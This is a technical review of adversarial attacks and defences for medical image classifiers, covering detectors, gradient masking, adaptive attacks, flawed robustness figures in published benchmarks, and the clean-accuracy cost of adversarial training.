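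More noise increases R only while the classifier can still classify the noisy images accurately. Retraining the classifier on noisy images helps maintain that accuracy, as does putting a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier, roughly as MedRDF does, but neither method closes a gap of this size.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates it by counting votes and allows for chance. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R = 0.62 at the same σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R rises only to 0.95, and certifying 7.0 would still take a σ of about 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white. Without this calculation, even a lopsided vote does not prove that a prediction is robust. Classifying so many copies makes a smoothed classifier hundreds or thousands of times slower. It also loses clean accuracy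 to the noise and has to abstain when the vote is too close.

### Refusing suspicious images

A detector is a second classifier that labels each image as clean or attacked. It doesn't diagnose attacked images, so a doctor has to look at the ones it rejects. Attacked medical images are unusually easy to detect because their features in the deeper layers of a network separate almost completely from those of clean images. In photographs, the features of clean and attacked images are more alike.

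Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, built detectors for attacked lung CT, mammogram and brain MRI images. They used PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 0.004, about one grey level. Their best detector, a ResNet-50, distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an accuracy of 100% on CT, 100% on mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. Weaker perturbations were more likely to go undetected. Training the detector on weaker attacks helped until the perturbations became too small for it to learn to detect.

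They also compared detection with adversarial training, on test sets made up of clean images and attacked copies of them:

| Defence | CT (%) | Mammogram (%) | MRI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Detector | 75.6 | 76.4 | 74.1 |
| Adversarial training | 75.8 | 66.6 | 87.9 |
| Both | 77.6 | 70.4 | 80.0 |

The detector and adversarial training rows measure slightly different things. Joel and colleagues dropped the images that the detector flagged and scored the classifier on the rest, counting each wrongly rejected clean image as an error. A perfect detector would score the classifier's clean accuracy, which was 75.4% for CT and 76.4% for mammograms, and the detector row nearly matches both. On MRI it falls 18 points short of the clean 92.4%, because the detector missed some attacked images and rejected some clean ones. The adversarially trained network had to diagnose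 every image, including the attacked ones. The two defences look equal on CT, but patients whose images were attacked got a diagnosis with adversarial training and a referral with the detector.

Detectors typically reject some clean images too. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector rejects 10% of clean images, then report the share of attacked images it catches. In a clinic, nearly all images are clean. If attackers tamper with one in 10,000, a detector at this threshold rejects about 1,000 clean images for every attacked one it catches. Somebody has to read all of those images, and may soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Rejecting images also does little to stop an attacker who only wants to delay a diagnosis.

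### Two layers: Medical Aegis

Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, combined a cleaner with a detector after finding that existing detectors did badly against an attacker who knew about them. The attack they used fools the classifier and also pushes the image's internal features towards those of clean images. A well-known detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.7% and 5.2% against this attack on retinal photographs, meaning that it rated almost every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones.

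One experiment tested which features an attacker can control in a ResNet-50. The attack raised the average activation in each layer as far as a budget of 4/256 allowed. The average rose by 7% in the first layer and by 481% in the second-to-last. Most detectors use the deep layers because attacks leave the largest traces there, but an attacker who knows about the detector can also change the features in those layers at will. JPEG compression at quality 70 reduced the 481% increase to 54%.

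The two layers of the defence are based on those measurements. The first, the Cushion, compresses every incoming image as a JPEG, at quality 80 in the main tests. This leaves the attacker less room but isn't meant to stop attacks by itself. The second, the Shield, has a separate detector for each diagnosis. When the classifier predicts "healthy", the detector for that class checks whether features from shallow and deep network layers look like those of a clean healthy image. Yao and colleagues trained the detectors adversarially. At each step, PGD altered images from other classes to raise the detector's score, and the detector then learned to reject them. The attack budget grew from 1/256 to 16/256 over the 25 passes through the data.

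The Shield and Cushion were tested on retinal photographs and chest X-rays against attackers who knew the defence's weights and used an approximate gradient for the compression. The Shield alone had an AUC of 90% to 93%, which rose to at least 98.7% with the Cushion. The classifier keeps its own weights, so clean accuracy can fall only if the compression removes useful detail or the detector rejects clean images.

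The layers don't always help each other. Against the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, adding the Cushion lowered the detector's AUC on retinal photographs from 97.7% to 92.3%. Compression may erase most of such a small perturbation, leaving the detector less to find. If so, some of the missed images may be harmless by the time they reach the classifier. Checking this would require counting the attacked images that both got past the detector and received a wrong diagnosis, which the AUC doesn't measure.

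## When is a reported robustness figure wrong?

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, so a weak or faulty attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Sometimes a reader can spot the fault in the results table because the figures are in a mathematically impossible order. More often the table looks fine, and the fault appears only when someone designs an attack for that defence.

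### Checks that need only the results table

Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. The attacker can leave an image unchanged, so every image the network already misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker. If accuracy goes up under attack, the attack has turned some wrong answers into right ones. This can happen when the software alters every test image, including the misclassified ones, and scores only the altered versions.

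Robust accuracy also can't rise as ε grows, and it should reach zero once ε is large enough. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a limiting case in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If ε is half the range from black to white, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so the network has to give them all the same diagnosis. If ε is the full range, the attacker can replace a healthy retina with a diseased one, and only a network that gives the same answer to every possible image would keep any accuracy. An attack that fails even at these values of ε isn't working, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero.

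PGD, which takes many steps, should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, which takes one, because it can reach the same perturbation and then refine it. If it does worse, the step size may be too large or the search may be stuck. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the original run stopped too early. Medical papers often use 10 or 20 steps, whereas Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on small photographs at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000.

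Finally, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. Random guessing should not beat a gradient attack either. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest trying 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget. If one of them fools the network on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs fixing.

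Two of these failures have already come up in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, where accuracy under FGSM rose with ε and Square Attack was more effective than PGD. Both happened on undefended networks, so a failed check shows that an attack missed some adversarial examples but not why it missed them. On a defended network, researchers usually suspect gradient masking.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values makes the loss change in steps as the input changes. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point, even though adversarial examples are as close to the original image as before.

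Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which a defence can do this, with an attack for each. All three apply to defences from the previous section:

- **Steps with no usable gradient**, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence on the image but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, it is often enough to pretend that the cleaning did nothing. The name for this is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
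- **Randomness**, as in voting over noisy copies. The gradient from one run depends on the noise in that run, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- **Very long computations**, as in diffusion-based purification. The gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up on its way back through the steps. The attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave alone.

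They tried these attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about eight grey levels, which is a large part of why it became the standard defence.

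*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews nine works on robustness testing and presents new software. It reports that the apparent robustness of purification also collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the defence's randomness, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several purified copies.

Masking can also be unintentional. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined networks that sort ballot images into two classes. The trained networks often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and limited numerical precision then left PGD-style attacks with a gradient of zero. On one network, accuracy under attack didn't change steadily with ε. A melanoma-or-benign classifier also has two classes, so it could fail in the same way.

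*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, too, sometimes produces networks that look more robust than they are. The second term in the TRADES loss resembles logit pairing, an older method that researchers abandoned because it masked gradients. According to Talluri, the risk depends on the batch size, the learning rate and β. A TRADES robustness figure measured only with PGD therefore needs confirmation from another kind of attack, especially if the researchers tuned β on a new dataset.

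### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. BPDA and EOT are general methods for building one. Carlini and colleagues consider testing with adaptive attacks the most important part of any defence paper. Existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences, so they may well work poorly against a new defence even if it is not robust. The evaluator should ask why the standard attack might fail, then change the loss, the gradient or the starting point to address that. The defender may keep secret only something easily replaced, such as random noise drawn afresh for each image.

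*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reported that, on three medical datasets, simple detectors reached an AUC of over 98% against every attack tested. Those were standard attacks, designed to fool the classifier but not a detector. An adaptive attack also imitates the features of clean images to get past the detector, and Yao and colleagues argue that a detector alone can't defeat an attacker who knows how it works.

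Passing the checks above doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong to make it. The defence had shown none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. In one test on photographs at ε = 4/255, the noise seemed to raise a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.4%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 42.6%, lower than without the noise.

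Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences would probably satisfy every item. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist as the reason for running AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and doesn't adapt to a new defence. Talluri cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

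Talluri advises screening for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks, and reporting the worst result over several kinds of perturbation instead of the average. On leading CIFAR-10 models, the average and the worst case differed by 23.5 percentage points. These tests used small photographs, so the gap may be different on medical images, but the reason for reporting the worst case still applies.

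Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. AI agents may help test more defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tested models from early 2025, the strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but the same model broke only 9 of 51 in real research code.

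### The skin-lesion benchmark

The checks matter for a recent comparison of backbones. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in dermoscopic images. Of their 3,297 images (1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant), they kept 660 for testing. They trained each backbone once normally and once with ten-step PGD adversarial training. They concluded that ConvNeXt is by far the easiest to defend, and that networks built for efficiency, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, are exceptionally hard to defend.

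Here are their results for the defended networks:

| Backbone | Clean (%) | Clean AUC | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Two AutoAttack parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 60.15 | 0.452 | 82.73 | 66.21 | 27.88 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.15 | 0.673 | 85.61 | 64.70 | 46.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15 | 0.889 | 66.36 | 19.85 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52 | 0.393 | 80.76 | 46.06 | 7.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27 | 0.920 | 81.21 | 78.64 | 73.79 |

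Three of the five rows cannot be measurements of robust accuracy. The defended ResNet50 classified 397 of the 660 clean images correctly, but 546 after FGSM altered them, so the attack must have corrected at least 149 misclassifications. It must have corrected at least 102 for DenseNet121 and at least 226 for EfficientNet-B2. ResNet50 also classified 40 more images correctly under PGD than it did on clean images.

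Every figure in the last column is below the clean accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the figures are correct, because AutoAttack's counting method prevents its result from exceeding clean accuracy even if the network or the test is faulty.

The clean results are odd as well. An AUC of 0.452 or 0.393 means that the network tended to score benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones, yet the undefended versions of these two networks had AUCs above 0.95 on the same task. EfficientNet-B2 would also have had a higher clean accuracy if it had labelled every lesion benign.

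Neethunath and colleagues also report F1 scores, from which we can work out how many malignant lesions each network detected. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is that number. ResNet50 made 263 errors on clean images and had an F1 of 0.3601, so it detected 74. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, about 300 of its lesions were malignant and 360 benign, so ResNet50 missed three-quarters of the malignant ones. EfficientNet-B2 detected 250 malignant lesions, but it also called roughly 300 of the benign ones malignant. DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 leaned towards "benign", detecting 112 and 109 malignant lesions. Only ConvNeXt, which detected 262, was reasonably balanced. Whatever went wrong seems to have pushed clean images towards one diagnosis or the other.

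The attack also has weaknesses. Neethunath and colleagues call AutoAttack the gold standard but ran only two of its four parts, Square Attack and the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy. The part that uses the difference of logits ratio doesn't work on a two-class task, but they could have run FAB. They also trained the networks at ε = 2/255 and tested them at 4/255. This is legitimate, but the results may partly measure how quickly each network's robustness falls beyond the training ε. Testing at a larger ε can't explain why accuracy rose.

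ConvNeXt and MobileNetV2 pass the checks that can be made from the table. The gap between them, 73.79% against 0.15%, is much too large to be sampling error, though each figure comes from a single training run. ConvNeXt's score may still be too high. Its undefended version kept 12.73% accuracy under the same two attacks, while the other four undefended networks kept 0.3% or less, so the attacks may have worked less well on this backbone. The claim that ConvNeXt beats the runner-up by more than 25 points depends on the figure for DenseNet121, which is one of those that failed the checks.

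### What could have caused it?

Neethunath and colleagues don't comment on the reversal, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

Batch normalization is one possible cause of a wrong figure. It rescales each internal feature using a mean and variance. In training mode, the network computes these from the current batch of images. In test mode, it uses averages stored during training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) points out that the batch values and stored averages usually end up almost equal in ordinary training but may not in adversarial training. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found clearly different averages for clean and attacked images. If the stored averages came from attacked images, they would fit clean images badly, which could shift the output towards one class.

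Accidentally leaving the defended networks in training mode, where they normalize with averages from the test batch instead of stored averages, could have a similar effect, lowering clean accuracy and raising accuracy under attack. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) tested a network on handwritten digits under an iterated attack. Switching from stored averages to test-batch averages raised its accuracy under attack from 7% to 69% but lowered its accuracy on clean images.

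This would explain why ConvNeXt shows no reversal. It uses layer normalization, which, as *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) explains, normalizes each image separately, without batch averages. But MobileNetV2 uses batch normalization, and its accuracy still fell under FGSM, as expected. The undefended networks also look normal, so the mistake would have to affect only the defended ones. Batch normalization is also common in adversarially trained networks that show no reversal, including Wide-ResNets like the ones in the Messidor table.

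Label leaking is another possible explanation. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, which therefore contains information about the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that a network trained on FGSM images can learn to use this information and then classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. A network that had learned to rely on the perturbation instead of the lesion would do poorly on clean images, which fits the poor AUCs.

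However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) associates label leaking with one-step training, and reports it even when the attack didn't use true labels. Neethunath and colleagues trained with ten steps, which makes label leaking less likely. It is still possible because their training budget was only two grey levels, and FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations when the budget is small.

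The cause may also be more mundane, such as a clean column that came from a different saved version of the network. An evaluator with the trained networks could sort this out in an afternoon by rerunning every column in test mode, then repeating FGSM with the network's own prediction in place of the true label. If the reversal disappears in the first test, the mode caused it. If it disappears only in the second, label leaking is more likely. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models so that others can run checks like these.

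### What counts as a successful attack?

Attack success rates cause a different kind of error, because papers define them differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the network to classify the original image correctly and others don't. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack gave a success rate of 45%. Counting every image that is wrong after the attack gives 510 / 1,000, or 51%, but the network had already misclassified 110 of those before the attack. The second definition overstates the attack's success more when the network is less accurate on clean images.

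This affects the largest recent study of transfer attacks on medical images. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested seven networks on four datasets of tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, making 3,500 combinations in all. For each combination, they recorded the success rate and measured how much the image had changed, using the ℓ2 distance, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and SSIM, a measure of visual similarity.

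The success rate had almost no correlation with any of the three, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.03 across all the networks. It also barely changed with the budget, ε. For transfer attacks between convolutional networks, it rose from 75.5% to 79.0% as ε grew sixteenfold. For vision transformers, it stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate measures something separate from the size of the perturbation, and that papers should report several measures together.

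The recommendation is sensible, but the flat curve probably has a simpler cause. Curl and colleagues used networks with weights learned from everyday photographs and didn't train them further on the medical images. They also counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success. A network that hasn't learned to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion will get about 86% of them wrong by guessing. Most of the "successes" may therefore have been misclassified before the attack, which would leave few images for a larger ε to change. Subtracting each network's error rate on clean images would show whether this happened.

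The correlations are weak because of the same flatness, since ε largely determines how much the image changes. Curl and colleagues found a perfect inverse ranking between PSNR and ℓ2 distance because both are calculated from the same squared pixel differences.

One result seems to depend less on the starting error rate. An attack that combined the gradients of several networks had a transfer success rate of 92.3%, compared with about 81% for each of the other attacks on the same images. The combined attack used all the networks in a family, and the targets came from the same family, so it may have included the target's own gradients, in which case it wasn't a black-box attack.

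### How often do medical papers use only FGSM or PGD?

Weak testing is common in this field. The survey by Dong and colleagues lists the attacks used to test about 70 medical defences published between 2018 and 2024, including some for segmentation and reconstruction. By a rough count, 30 of them were tested only with FGSM, PGD and close variants, and about seven of those only with FGSM. Five were tested with AutoAttack. The earliest papers couldn't have used AutoAttack, which came out in 2020, but most of the defences on the list were published after that.

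Ashraf and colleagues cite another survey, which found that researchers often use FGSM, PGD and iterated FGSM on medical images because they consider them the most effective attacks. These attacks are effective against undefended networks, but so is almost any other attack. An evaluator also learns very little by adding iterated FGSM to PGD, since the two differ mainly in where they start. Carlini and colleagues advise against counting such similar attacks as a diverse set, and against relying on the attack that the network trained on, because the defence may have overfitted to it.

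*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) continues this practice, testing small networks on seven medical datasets with FGSM and ten-step PGD. But it describes this as a stress test and states that the results are not a comprehensive assessment against stronger or adaptive attacks.

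## How much clean accuracy do the defences cost?

Nearly all images in a clinic are unaltered, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy harms patients whose images nobody attacked. The best reference point for medical images is the benchmark by Dong and colleagues (2023, revised 2024). It compares five kinds of adversarial training with an undefended network on the same images, and tests them all with AutoAttack. In most of its comparisons, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points.

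### Five defences on retinal and skin images

The benchmark uses Messidor, which has 240 test images, and ISIC 2017, which has 2,750 dermoscopic images of three kinds of skin lesion, 2,000 of them for training. Dong and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and tested it at budgets of up to 8/255. They ran a ResNet-18 on both the full tasks and simpler two-class versions, and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 and a MobileNetV2 on the full tasks only.

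Here are the results for the full tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, both in percent:

| Training | Messidor, ResNet-18 | Messidor, Wide-ResNet | Messidor, MobileNetV2 | ISIC, ResNet-18 | ISIC, Wide-ResNet | ISIC, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50.0 / 0.0 | 63.7 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 0.1 | 69.6 / 0.0 | 57.3 / 0.0 |
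| PGD | 46.7 / 28.3 | 57.9 / 41.5 | 44.9 / 24.2 | 52.0 / 20.9 | 62.4 / 31.8 | 50.6 / 23.2 |
| TRADES | 44.6 / 12.5 | 58.5 / 42.8 | 43.6 / 25.0 | 52.9 / 12.7 | 63.1 / 32.3 | 51.3 / 23.7 |
| MART | 42.5 / 36.7 | 56.6 / 40.3 | 40.8 / 26.8 | 49.6 / 14.0 | 61.8 / 33.8 | 49.2 / 25.3 |
| MPAdvT | 47.3 / 29.8 | 59.2 / 43.7 | 45.6 / 27.0 | 52.8 / 22.5 | 63.7 / 34.0 | 52.8 / 25.5 |
| HAT | 46.7 / 1.7 | 61.2 / 43.9 | 46.1 / 27.5 | 57.1 / 12.5 | 65.2 / 34.7 | 53.7 / 27.3 |

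All 30 defended networks have lower clean accuracy than the undefended network in the same column. The drop ranges from 2.4 points, for HAT with MobileNetV2 on Messidor, to 10.4 points, for MART with ResNet-18 on ISIC. Averaged over the six columns, the drop is about 3 points for HAT, 5 for MPAdvT, 6 each for PGD training and TRADES, and 8 for MART.

With two classes, the defences reduce clean accuracy more on retinal images than on ISIC. The reverse is true with several classes, so the loss on one task is a poor guide to the loss on another. On two-class Messidor, the undefended ResNet-18 scores 71.3%, and the defended ones score between 55.0% (MART) and 62.5% (HAT). Random guessing would score 50%, so MART loses about three-quarters of the undefended network's lead over guessing, although Dong and colleagues describe the clean loss in these experiments as slight. On two-class ISIC, four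 of the defences lower accuracy by less than 4 points and the fifth doesn't lower it at all.

The ranking of the defences also changes with the network. HAT has the highest clean and robust accuracy on both the Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2. On ResNet-18, its accuracy on Messidor under AutoAttack is only 1.7%, the lowest of the five defences. (Testing with PGD alone would have given 11.3%.) Network size can't explain this, because HAT does well on MobileNetV2, which is smaller than ResNet-18.

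A difference in procedure might explain this. The Messidor test set has 240 images, so a score from a single test must correspond to a whole number of images. The ResNet-18 scores do, except those for MPAdvT, but more than half of the scores for the other two backbones do not. For example, 58.5% would be 140.4 images. These scores may be averages over several training runs or come from a different split of the data. Either way, differences in HAT's scores across backbones may partly reflect differences in how the experiment was run.

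The choice of defence also depends on how strong an attack the hospital expects. On the three-class ISIC task with ResNet-18, HAT is more accurate than PGD training on clean images and under attacks with a budget of two grey levels (45.3% against 43.7%). At eight grey levels, it is less accurate (12.5% against 20.9%). Another caveat for the ISIC figures is that the standard AutoAttack can't run in full on three classes.

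A defence reduces the total number of errors only if attacks are common enough. On Messidor with the Wide-ResNet, PGD training adds 5.8 errors per 100 clean images and prevents 41.5 per 100 attacked ones. If all errors matter equally, it helps only when more than 5.8 / (5.8 + 41.5), or 12%, of images are attacked. For HAT, the threshold is 5%. Both thresholds are far above any plausible rate of tampering across a whole hospital, although a fraudulent clinic might attack most of the images it submits to an insurer.

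### How much of this is chance?

A network's accuracy on a test set is an estimate of its accuracy on all such images. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. With 240 images and a p near 50%, that is ±6.3 points. With the 750 ISIC images, it is ±3.6. The difference between two networks is less certain than either score alone. If their errors were independent, the margin would be about ±9 points on Messidor and ±5 on ISIC.

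By this standard, none of the 15 losses in clean accuracy in the Messidor columns is distinguishable from zero, since the largest is 7.7 points. On ISIC, 11 of the 15 losses are distinguishable from zero, and the other four are all three for HAT and one for MPAdvT. The losses on two-class Messidor are also distinguishable from zero, though only barely for HAT and TRADES.

The comparisons between defences come out worse:

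- On the Wide-ResNet, no gap between two defences survives on either dataset, in clean or robust accuracy. HAT's first place there could easily be luck.
- On ResNet-18, some gaps in robust accuracy are too large for chance. On Messidor, PGD training beats TRADES by 16 points and HAT by 27. On ISIC, it beats TRADES by 8 and MART by 7.
- MART's lead over PGD training on Messidor with ResNet-18, 36.7% against 28.3%, is right at the limit.

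Adversarial training still appears to lower clean accuracy on Messidor. All 30 comparisons in the table show a loss, which would rarely happen by chance. This is weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments would give, because the five defences in each column are compared with the same undefended network and all the backbones are tested on the same images. But if the defences didn't lower accuracy, at least one of the six undefended networks should have scored below some of the defended networks in its column.

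A paired test could detect much smaller differences in accuracy. Both networks classify the same photographs, and most photographs are easy for both or hard for both, so only the ones that one network gets right and the other gets wrong help show which network is better. McNemar's test uses just those photographs. If the undefended network is right on b of them and the defended network on c, the difference is roughly (b − c) / √(b + c) standard errors from zero.

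On Messidor with the Wide-ResNet, the PGD-trained network classifies about 14 fewer images correctly than the undefended one, so b − c is about 14. Treating the networks as independent amounts to assuming that b + c is about 115, which puts the loss 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they differed on only 30 images, with the undefended network right on 22 and the defended one right on 8, the loss would be 2.6 standard errors from zero and hard to attribute to chance. If they differed on 80, it would be 1.6 standard errors from zero. The published accuracies are compatible with all three totals. Researchers should publish their predictions for each image so that readers can quickly count how often the networks differ.

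Larger test sets would also help. Detecting a three-point drop in clean accuracy without a paired comparison takes about 2,000 test images, more than Messidor has in total.

Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs. Networks trained by the same method from different random starting weights perform differently, and a single run with and without the defence can't separate this variation from the defence's effect. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, repeated every training run five times on microscope images of tumours. Adversarial training lowered the average clean AUC of a ResNet-50 from 0.960 to 0.954 on kidney cancer, which is within the spread between runs. On stomach cancer it fell from 0.782 to 0.754, a difference of more than three standard errors. The researchers trained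 the defended networks on perturbations of only 0.0015, far smaller than those of Dong and colleagues, so these drops are closer to the minimum than to what is typical.

### When clean accuracy went up

Two results in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues go against the general pattern. In one, on the two-class ISIC task, HAT scores 68.6% on clean images, compared with 64.9% for the undefended ResNet-18. The gain of 3.7 points is about 28 of the 750 images, which is within the ±5 points expected from chance if the two networks' errors are independent. The gain might still be statistically significant in a paired test if the networks agree on most images.

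The baseline is also weak. The undefended Wide-ResNet scores 69.6% on the three-class version of this task, which ought to be harder. A defence that beats a poorly trained network may only be making up for some of the poor training, so HAT's advantage might disappear against a better-trained one. The comparison also doesn't show whether any of these scores is better than always predicting the most common lesion.

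The other exception is in chest X-rays. Dong and colleagues drew 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. They trained a ResNet-18 and measured its AUC, here in percent:

| Training | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.0 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 35.5 |
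| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 30.4 |

Training at the smaller perturbation budget raised the clean AUC by 2.6 points. MPAdvT raised it by 1.3 points at that budget and lowered it by 0.8 points at the larger one. Dong and colleagues think small perturbations act as extra training data, because X-rays share much the same background and anatomy.

This is plausible, but the gain may not last with more data. Extra variety helps most when images are scarce, and this network was trained on only 7% of the dataset. The gain could also be due to chance. If a disease appears in 100 of the 2,000 test images, an AUC of 71 has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over 14 diseases might reduce that to 1 point, so a gain of 2.6 points is suggestive at best.

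The robustness that came with it is also modest. When attacked at the budget it was trained for, the network with the best clean AUC scores 51.7, barely better than guessing, and PGD was the only attack used. These figures support the claim that training with a small budget can add some protection against very faint attacks without an obvious loss of clean performance, but they don't support it for a budget of eight grey levels.

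### Can dual batch normalization make robustness free?

The best-known claim that a medical network can be robust at no cost comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They blamed the loss of clean accuracy on batch normalization. For a feature x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this step computes

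γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) Clean and attacked images have different averages inside the network, so a single set of these numbers has to compromise between them.

Dual batch normalization gives the network two sets, an idea that *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* had tested on photographs. All the other weights stay common to both. One training step works as follows:

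1. Make an attacked copy of each image in the batch with ten steps of PGD.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the first set of normalization layers, and compute the loss.
3. Run the attacked copies through it with the second set, and compute the loss again.
4. Add the two losses, and update the weights.

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to find torn ligaments in knee MRI, malignant tumours in lung CT, and several diseases in chest X-rays from CheXpert. CheXpert was by far the largest dataset, with 191,027 frontal images available for training. Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two small datasets and lowered it less on CheXpert. When they used dual batch normalization, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of an undefended network on any of the three datasets. The perturbation budget was 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, about a sixth of the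 budget in the Dong benchmark.

The CT and MRI averages are indeed close. On CT, the AUC was 0.952 without the defence and 0.955 with it. The chest X-ray figures, which Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) give in the supplement to the preprint, are less reassuring:

| Disease | Undefended AUC | Dual batch normalization AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.177 |
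| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.457 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.396 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 | 0.350 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse) | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.426 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.330 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.383 |

The average barely changes, but the AUC falls by more than 6 points for pneumonia and 7 for pneumothorax. Neither fall is significant because the test set has only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001. The sensitivities for pneumothorax, 0.714 and 0.569, appear to represent five and four detections out of seven cases. A test this small could miss a very large loss, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the networks are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, and then rule out anything larger.

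The preprint's confidence intervals for pneumothorax can't be right. The undefended network's interval, 0.836 to 0.895, is only about ±3 points and doesn't overlap the defended network's, 0.748 to 0.834, which is incompatible with a p-value of 0.33. With seven cases, the real uncertainty is more like ±17 points.

A better test used 22,433 X-rays from another institution. On these, the network with dual batch normalization did better than an ordinary adversarially trained one. It nearly matched the undefended network, doing slightly worse on cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis. This is good evidence that the defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly when the perturbation budget is small.

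A more basic problem is that someone has to choose between the network's two modes for every image. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both modes of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With the normalization layers for clean images, the network had 94.9% clean accuracy and 0.1% under AutoAttack. With those for attacked images, it had 82.8% and 46.2%, so neither mode had both the high clean accuracy and the robustness. The results barely changed when the two modes shared their means and standard deviations and differed only in γ and β. Most of the difference therefore lies in γ and β, which are well under 1% of a network's parameters.

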